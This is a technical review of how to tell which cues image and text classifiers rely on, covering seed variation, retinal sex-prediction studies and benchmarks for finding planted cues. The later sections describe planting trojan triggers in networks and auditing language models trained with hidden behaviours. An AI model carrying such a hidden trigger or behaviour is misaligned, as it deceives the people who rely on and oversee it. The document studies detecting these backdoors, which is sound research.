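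Training data can lead every network to the same shortcut. One skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks improved its predictions, so a second network trained in the same way should use them too. In an underspecified task, by contrast, a network could do equally well without the shortcut, and whether it learns the shortcut may depend on the random seed. Repeating the training with different seeds therefore helps to locate the problem. If all the networks fail in the same way on new data, the cause is probably in the training data, whereas different failures show that the data allowed several equally good solutions.

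One of their experiments measured how much language models rely on gender. They trained BERT from scratch five times, changing only the seed, then trained each version 20 more times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting networks were about equally good, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. For each of many professions, the researchers then calculated

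Δ = s(woman, doctor) − s(man, doctor),

where s(woman, doctor) is the network's similarity rating for a sentence about a woman walking and the same sentence about a doctor. Each profession takes the place of "doctor" in turn. A network that ignores gender should get about zero every time. The researchers compared the results with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was as low as 0.3 in some networks and as high as 0.7 in others.

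A second task was to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy varied only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work on different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Accuracy hardly predicted reliance on gender (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so choosing the most accurate network would not have helped. But like TCAV scores, the correlations with employment figures don't measure the size of the effect.

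Networks that came from the same first stage of training tended to resemble each other, especially on the pronoun task. An investigator who repeats only the final stage will therefore underestimate the variation. The results also cast doubt on comparisons that use only one network of each design. If Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa only once each, the seeds rather than the designs may explain why some cues affected one network and not the other.

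Image networks vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, which classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. They also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights in the final stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Only 287 photographs came from that camera, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the difference (P = 0.007).

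### How much explanations vary between equally good networks

Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested how it affects attribution maps. They trained networks repeatedly on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only details such as the seed and the order of the examples. They drew maps with SHAP and integrated gradients, then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a map. If *M* is that classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the two networks is

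C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|.

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. The average was about 0.33, so the classifier was right about five times out of six.

This measure probably exaggerates the disagreement. Two networks may rely on the same region while their maps differ faintly but regularly in a few pixels, which is enough for the classifier to tell them apart. Watson and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy on the same maps they had trained it on. A linear classifier can separate even random maps perfectly if each map has more pixels than there are maps. They contrast the networks with support vector machines, an older design whose consistency was 94%. But they tested those only on digits, and training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so the seed has little effect.

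Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used a more direct measure. They trained 100 networks in each setting, compared maps only where two networks gave the same answer, and calculated what share of the highest-scoring features the maps had in common. Two random maps would share about 10% of their top tenth. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced less overlap than changing the order of the examples. On two datasets of small images, the sources of randomness differed less in their effects. Having more near-optimal networks did not necessarily mean that their maps disagreed more.

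*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares tree-based and linear models on cases where they make the same predictions, and reports that their attributions still differ, which it calls the "Explanation Lottery". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. It proposes fixing a list of concepts before training and making every model express its output through them. This makes the explanations of different models easier to compare, but two models could still give the same concept different weight.

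All of these comparisons use attributions. A fixed-model test on each network would better show whether the networks rely on a cue equally.

### Predicting sex from the retina

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted sex from retinal photographs. It had learned from about 1.8 million photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening programme. Its AUC was 0.97 on new photographs from both, but this did not test the network on an unfamiliar source.

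Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used software that lets doctors train a network without writing code. With 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, the network reached an AUC of 0.93. They trained it a second time and got 0.93 again, so its success didn't depend on a lucky random seed, though the two networks may have used different cues.

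The network's accuracy was 86.5% on new UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The Moorfields patients were older, many had eye disease, and the hospital used a different camera. Disease seems to have been the main cause of the drop, since accuracy was 85.4% on the 144 photographs with a healthy fovea and 69.4% on the 108 with a diseased one. If the camera or the patients' age had caused most of the drop, accuracy on the healthy foveas should have fallen much further. But the standard error for those 144 photographs is about 3 percentage points, so camera or age could still have had a modest effect.

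Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important to the network. But an eye with a diseased fovea often has damage elsewhere, and such photographs may be unfamiliar to a network trained mostly on healthy eyes. Comparing the network's accuracy on these eyes with its accuracy on eyes that have equally severe disease outside the fovea would separate these explanations. The network was 77.0% accurate on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, so it can still use at least some of its cues when much of the detail is lost.

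The task may be harder in general with a clinic's patients. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that Munk and colleagues trained on 135,667 photographs from an eye clinic in Bern. Its AUC was only 0.80, although it was trained on nearly as many photographs as Korot's.

*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of people, as the fingerprint study did, using 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore. The AUC for a single photograph was 0.89 for people under 65 and 0.82 for older people. On photographs centred on the optic disc, it was 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants. Sex was predictable in every group, but the cues were weaker, or harder to extract, in some groups than in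 others. All the photographs came from one research programme and one model of camera, so the study doesn't test whether the result holds with other cameras.

Testing a network on people who should lack a cue can also help show whether it needs that cue. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, suspected that their network detected a patchy pattern in women's retinas. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random. Women with Turner syndrome have only one, so they should lack the pattern, but the network still classified 33 of 36 of their photographs as female. It evidently doesn't need the pattern, though it might use it when it is present.

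### Whether the named regions conflict

| Study | Method | Regions named |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | Heat maps | Optic disc, vessels, macula |
| Dieck and colleagues | Covering parts of 120 photographs with grey squares | Disc in 80%, centre of the macula in about 50% |
| Korot and colleagues | Comparing healthy and diseased foveas | Fovea |
| Korot and colleagues | Heat maps | Disc and large vessels |
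| Betzler and colleagues | Heat maps, and photographs without the disc | Disc |

The fovea is the centre of the macula, so the studies disagree less than their wording suggests. But the agreement isn't strong evidence, because heat maps may highlight conspicuous structures such as the disc even when a network doesn't rely on them.

Some of the differences come from the methods. Korot and colleagues made their heat maps with a version of the network adapted for smaller devices, so even the two Korot rows don't describe quite the same model. Betzler and colleagues trained separate networks for photographs centred on the disc, on the macula and on other areas. The higher AUC for the disc shows that those photographs contain more information about sex, but it doesn't show that a network given the whole retina relies on the disc.

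Preparing the photographs differently can also change the cues. Dieck and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy from each photograph, which sharpened the vessels but removed much of the difference in colour. They found a difference between the sexes in the angles between vessels but not in colour. Yamashita and colleagues, whose study they were responding to, had found both. Dieck's group also found little overlap between predictions from the original and the altered photographs, and they infer that colour carries useful information about sex.

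Redundancy probably explains much of the rest. Betzler's network still had an AUC of 0.69 on 649 photographs that did not include the disc. This was well below its usual performance, but the photographs also lacked the thick vessels around the disc, so the missing disc may not account for the whole drop. Betzler and colleagues also cite a South Korean team, led by Y. D. Kim, which found that erasing either the fovea or the vessels lowered the AUC. Several regions therefore seem to contain information about sex, and none contains all of it.

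When cues are redundant, equally accurate networks can easily rely on different ones. Suppose a cue in the disc and a cue in the macula each separate men from women by one standard deviation, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.9 within each sex. By the formula used earlier for the X-ray patches, a network that uses only the disc has an AUC of 0.760, and one that averages the two cues has an AUC of 0.766, a difference too small to detect with most test sets. In a population where the disc no longer differs between the sexes, the disc-only network's AUC falls to 0.50 and the averaging network's falls to 0.64, while a network that uses only the macula stays at 0.76.

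D'Amour and colleagues showed this with models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually choose one from each cluster. The team built 1,000 predictors that differed in which variants they used. The predictors did about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. Performance in the two groups was only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

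Some networks can use only certain cues. In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues used a BagNet, which scores small patches of a picture separately and averages the scores. It did about as well as Inception-v3, a standard network that can combine distant parts of a picture. Patches of the disc mostly favoured "male" and patches of the macula mostly favoured "female". A BagNet can't measure the distance from the disc to the fovea, because no patch contains both. Local cues are therefore enough for that level of performance, but Inception-v3 may still use the distance.

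### Men and women with diabetic eye disease

In 2025, Delavari and colleagues tested whether networks can also predict sex in eyes with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They chose 2,967 EyePACS photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The women were still 1.7 years older on average, or 0.16 standard deviations. Predicting sex from age alone would give an AUC of only about 0.55, so the age difference can't explain the networks' results.

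A network first trained on everyday photographs reached an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to predict sex from healthy eyes reached 0.75. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers divided the photographs into training and test sets but mention no rule for keeping each patient's photographs in the same set, so leakage may have raised both figures. They did not test the networks on data from another source.

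Heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues write that the network focuses on different regions by sex, but it has to process the photograph before it can predict the patient's sex, so it may use both regions in every eye. They drew each map for the class the network predicted, and Grad-CAM discards evidence against that class. If the disc is evidence for "male" and the macula is evidence for "female", as in the BagNet study, the maps will highlight the disc in men and the macula in women. The pattern may then have nothing to do with diabetes. However, the group's earlier maps of healthy eyes, drawn with the same method, highlighted similar regions in both sexes, which counts against this explanation.

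The researchers suggest that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage of the disease. Their data are poorly suited to testing the suggestion about men, because matching on severity removes most of any difference in how often men and women reach that stage. In the matched set, more photographs of women (59) than of men (41) showed proliferative disease, the opposite of what the researchers suggest.

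### A minimum protocol

The numbers below are judgements, not established standards.

1. Train at least ten networks of the original design with different seeds, and repeat every stage of training if possible. If all ten use the cue, up to 26% of seeds could still produce networks that don't, at 95% confidence. The general formula for *n* networks is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 45% for five networks and 14% for twenty.
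2. Decide in advance how close in accuracy the networks must be, and report how many qualify. Apicella and colleagues found that ten networks gave a poor estimate of that share, typically 14 percentage points away from the figure for all 100. With 30 networks, the typical error was about 5 points.
3. Train at least three designs with five seeds each, as D'Amour and colleagues did for a model that predicts kidney injury. For images, include one design that sees only small patches and one that can combine distant regions. Differences between designs mean little unless they are larger than the differences between seeds.
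4. Make the same cue edit and control edit for every network, and report each network's result as well as the average.
5. Use at least two outside sources, one that differs mainly in the device and one that differs mainly in the people. The Moorfields photographs differed in both, which made the drop harder to explain. Measure the cue directly in each source, and report the AUC as well as the accuracy, since a new camera may shift all the scores without changing their order.

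An auditor who can't retrain a commercial model can still test it on outside data, but the claim of reliance then applies only to that model. When the results disagree, the report should say how:

| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
| Some seeds use the cue and others don't | The share that use it, the range of effects, and whether the original network is among them |
| All seeds of one design use it, but another design doesn't | The designs tested, and whether the other design can represent the cue at all |
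| Every network uses it, but it doesn't predict the label elsewhere | The places, devices or groups where it fails, and a warning against using the model there |
| It predicts the label elsewhere, but the network loses accuracy | The direct measurement of the cue, and the result of repeating the edits on the new data |
| Different networks use different cues, and each cue predicts the label | All the cues, without calling any one of them the explanation |

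## How often the methods find a cue that was planted

The cues a network relies on are usually unknown, so researchers test a method by building a model that relies on a cue they planted and checking whether the method identifies it.

A fair test also needs clean models, meaning ones that don't rely on a planted cue. A method that always highlighted the corner of an X-ray would find every hospital tag planted there, but it would also wrongly flag the corner for every clean model. A method's detection rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports cues that a model doesn't use.

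### Building a model with a known cue

The most common way to plant a cue is to add a signal to the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, after pasting a hospital's tag onto every X-ray from before puberty. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups, and measured how many moved to the pre-puberty group. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% moved. A clean network had to stay below 10% for every signal and every class.

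This check matters because networks don't always learn a planted cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes sound classifiers trained on recordings in which a second sound accompanied the target, such as wind with birdsong. The researchers counted a shortcut as learned only if removing the second sound made the classifier significantly worse, which happened for four pairs of sounds.

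Researchers can also insert a trigger, or "trojan", a feature that makes an otherwise normal network give a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, briefly retrained an ImageNet network on data that contained 12 triggers. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that produced the answer "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and the network labelled pictures redrawn in that texture "ice cream". The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork that produced "cicada", and were planted by relabelling photographs that already contained them. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

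Li and colleagues tested SAIA, their language-model agent, on 130 models that they built without any training. To build each one, they wrapped an existing object detector in a program that lowers its score when a chosen attribute is missing. For example, a "bird" model might give full scores only to birds on a beach. The models cover 18 kinds of dependence, including colour, material, setting, and the age or sex of a person in the picture.

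The strength of the dependence is a number α between 0 and 1, and the paper defines it inconsistently. The main text says that the program multiplies the score by α and that a higher α means stronger reliance. Both cannot be true, because multiplying by 0.9 removes only a tenth of the score. The appendix reports that accuracy collapses when α rises above 0.5, which suggests

score without the attribute = (1 − α) × original score,

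but it also labels α = 1 "no discount", which fits the other formula. SAIA did better at 0.9 than at 0.5, so the formula above is probably the right one. A missing attribute would then remove nine-tenths of the score at α = 0.9 and half of it at α = 0.5.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, who also led the earlier tests that randomised networks' weights, wanted to know whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. His team planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They then compared each explanation map with an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. Identical maps score 1, and random ones score close to 0. The table gives the scores for the tag, first for the network that relied on it and then for the clean network.

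| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but almost as much when the network did not. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better in the clean network. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of the four methods reliably detected the blur.

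An investigator who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for such pictures and concluded that the maps would not alert an investigator to the shortcut. For every method except guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, but maps from two clean networks trained with different seeds might differ just as much. A map also cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

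*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It proposes a score for any type of explanation, based on comparing explanations from models with and without the cue. This is a sensible way to rank methods, but an investigator with a single suspect network has no version without the cue to compare it with.

Concept activation vectors (TCAV) gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both and did not implicate them in clean networks, but it missed the blur. Scores for ordinary clinical concepts were similar in networks with and without a planted cue, so someone who hadn't thought to test for the tag would not have noticed that a network relied on it. TCAV did give a false alarm elsewhere, when Goyal's team got the maximum score for a colour that their network ignored.

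The third type of explanation ranks training examples by how much they influenced the network's output for one input. When the network relied on the tag, tagged examples ranked higher, but only if the investigator chose a tagged picture as the input.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants learned about the possible shortcuts beforehand. The table shows median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

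| What participants saw | Clean, not warned | Clean, warned | Shortcut, not warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores and were warned rejected the faulty classifier. The warning may also have lowered ratings of the clean classifier. Among people who saw TCAV scores or only predictions, its median rating was 3 with the warning and 4 without it. People who saw training examples gave both classifiers the same rating.

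### Recognising a trigger from synthesised images

Casper's team first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

The main test used nine methods that need no pictures of the trigger. Most of them adjust an artificial image or patch until the network gives the target answer, in the hope that the result will resemble the trigger. For each method, the team showed 100 people ten images per trigger. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. Each person picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

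The best single method scored 49%. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share who did recognise it was

(0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 42%.

No method worked for the styles. Showing people all the images together gave the highest average, though not by a significant margin.

Even 42% overstates what such images would achieve in practice, because a real investigator has no list of eight options that includes the right answer. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest in which five teams tried to identify four secret triggers, all everyday objects, without such a list. The teams got 15 of the 20 answers right, and two teams named all four triggers.

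Both of those teams compared the altered network with an ordinary ImageNet network. One of them measured how sensitive each network was to each word in a long list and looked for the largest differences. This comparison works well for a planted trigger, because only one of the networks has it. It would fail for a shortcut in the training data, such as the photographer's tag, if both networks had learned it from the same photographs.

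Some of the wrong guesses may have been real cues. One trigger, a potted plant, made the network output "punching bag", and one team guessed "boxing gloves". A network could easily have learned to associate boxing gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs. The benchmark counts such a guess as a failure because its only correct answer is the cue that the researchers planted.

Style triggers remained unsolved. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), FEUD, a competing method designed mainly for patches, struggled with other triggers, especially styles. Neither the survey nor the contest included a test on a clean network, so neither provides a false-alarm rate.

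### SAIA's scores

Li's team used another language model, GPT-4, to judge which description of each model was closer to the truth, SAIA's or an alternative method's. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 picked SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative. The alternatives were an agent that doesn't re-examine its conclusions, the best of ten such agents, and a method that describes only the highest-scoring pictures.

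A preference of about 60% doesn't show how often SAIA was right. If its description was clearly better for 20% of the models, and GPT-4 chose at random for the rest, the result would be 60%, whether the remaining descriptions were all correct or all wrong.

In a smaller test that is easier to interpret, the team built ten models with two planted attributes each. Five gave full scores only when both attributes were present (for example, a wooden bench on a beach), and the other five gave full scores when either was present.

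| Models | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes needed | Agent without re-examination | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute enough | Agent without re-examination | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With so few models, a gap at least as large as SAIA's four against one would occur by chance about one time in five. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because when either attribute alone is enough, removing one leaves the score unchanged, as with the redundant cues in chest X-rays.

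SAIA found neither attribute for three models. This may be because, as the appendix reports, the agent sometimes names something that occurs alongside the real cues. For the bench model, it reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute, but that cannot explain why it found neither for these three models.

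The list of biases in SAIA's instructions also suited this benchmark, much of which consists of settings, colours and demographic attributes. An investigator facing an unfamiliar cue wouldn't have a list that suited it so well.

The researchers tested no clean models, and SAIA has no way to report that it found nothing. If no hypothesis passes its self-check within ten rounds, it returns the one that came closest. It would therefore name a cue for every clean model, although a careful user might take a low self-check score as a warning.

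### Newer comparisons

*ICON decomposition* (2026) includes one of the better tests of false alarms. The researchers simulated data in which they controlled which concepts affected a network's internal layers. Some concepts had no importance at all but were correlated with one that did, at strengths from 0 to 0.6. The study compares its own method, ICON, with three concept-based methods, including linear probes and concept vectors, and four classical statistical ones. The error is

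TVD = ½ Σ | a_i − b_i |,

where *a_i* is the share of importance a method gives to concept *i* and *b_i* is the true share. If vessels have all the importance and the ring around the optic disc has none, a method that splits the credit 60–40 has an error of 0.4.

Methods that examine one concept at a time increasingly overstated the importance of the unused concepts as the correlation rose. ICON had the lowest error in the internal layers, but its developers designed the test. All of these methods also require the investigator to list the concepts first.

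*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often a planted shortcut appears in the training data, from 0% to 100%. As a network relies more on the shortcut, a good method should score the real concepts as less important. The scores from the paper's own method followed this pattern closely, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. A drop in the real concepts' scores is a sign that the network has come to rely on something else, but it doesn't show what that is.

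*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attribution maps without retraining. In a picture with a trigger, the researchers replace only the pixels that the map ranks highest with pixels from the original picture. If the map is right, the trigger disappears and the result closely matches the original. This avoids the grey patches that make ordinary removal tests hard to interpret.

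SpRAy, which groups heat maps, did poorly when the planted cue was complicated or when very few examples lacked it, according to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The second problem is a serious weakness because strong shortcuts typically have few exceptions.

### Whether planted cues are easier to find than natural ones

The best argument for planted cues is that a method's failure to find one is informative. If heat maps cannot show whether a network relies on a tag that changes its answer on more than 85% of pictures, they are unlikely to do better with a faint cue in the retina. Planting cues also lets researchers compare methods on the same models, which they can't do with natural cues because nobody knows the correct answers.

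Finding a planted cue is less informative than failing to find one. Casper and colleagues warn that finding triggers may be much easier than real debugging, because implanting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) similarly objects that earlier work on text classifiers covered only extreme cases, and it uses milder shortcuts. Researchers also tend to plant things that people can name, such as forks and beaches, but people have no such name for the fine grain that reveals race in an X-ray.

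Triggers are harder to find than natural shortcuts in one respect, though. Each of Casper's patches appeared in only about one training picture in 3,000, whereas a shortcut has to be common in the training data to be useful to the network. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the photographer's tag, so anyone looking through them for the tag would have seen it.

Detection rates also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour, not only on the method used to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an automated investigator various tools for examining 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Models that had learned the behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. These models were not classifiers, but the same probably applies to classifiers. The detection rate for a planted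 cue therefore shouldn't be read as the chance of finding a natural one.

Investigators can get more relevant figures by planting cues in their own data. For example, the retinal team could slightly brighten the vessels in some of the men's photographs, train new networks, and give the networks to colleagues who don't know what changed. The team should also include networks trained on the unaltered photographs, and vary the strength of the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the share of training pictures that contained a planted patch, and found that its maps concentrated more on the patch as the share rose. Testing a method across a range like this shows how strong a cue must be before the method detects it.

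The table brings together the results for the main methods. "Not known" means that no score on planted cues is available for comparison.

| Method | What it needs | Planted cues found | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the input and retraining | Training data and a suspected region | Not known | Not known | Which of several sufficient cues the original network uses |
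| Attribution maps | The network's weights and pictures that contain the cue | Similarity to the tag of 0.47 to 0.88 | Similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 in clean networks | Blur, and anything absent from the picture |
| Grouped maps (SpRAy) | Many maps and a person to name the groups | Not known | Not known | Complicated cues and shortcuts with few exceptions |
| Concept vectors (TCAV) | Activations and examples of the suspected concept | Tag and stripes | None for the tag or stripes in clean networks, but the maximum score for an unused colour elsewhere | Blur, and any concept nobody tests |
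| Ranking training examples | Weights, training data and an input with the cue | More tagged examples near the top | Users rated clean and faulty classifiers alike | Cues absent from the chosen input |
| Altered images (such as StylEx) | A generator for that kind of picture | Not known | Not known | Cues that the generator can't draw or people can't see |
| Synthesised images | The network's weights | At best 49%, with eight options | Not measured | Styles |
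| Word-based concept vectors | Activations, a list of words and a clean network | All four secret triggers | Not measured | Cues that both networks learned |
| Sparse features | Activations and a person to judge the features | Removing 55 features cut agreement with gender from 87% to 54% | Not known | Anything the autoencoder fails to capture |
| Rules and edits by language models (UNMASK) | The classifier's probabilities and many texts | Not known | Not known | Topics, styles and other cues that don't fit a short rule |
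| Language-model agent (SAIA) | The classifier's scores and an image generator | Both cues in 4 of 5 models that needed both, and in 1 of 5 where either was enough | Not measured, but it always names a cue | Redundant cues and those that are hard to put into words |
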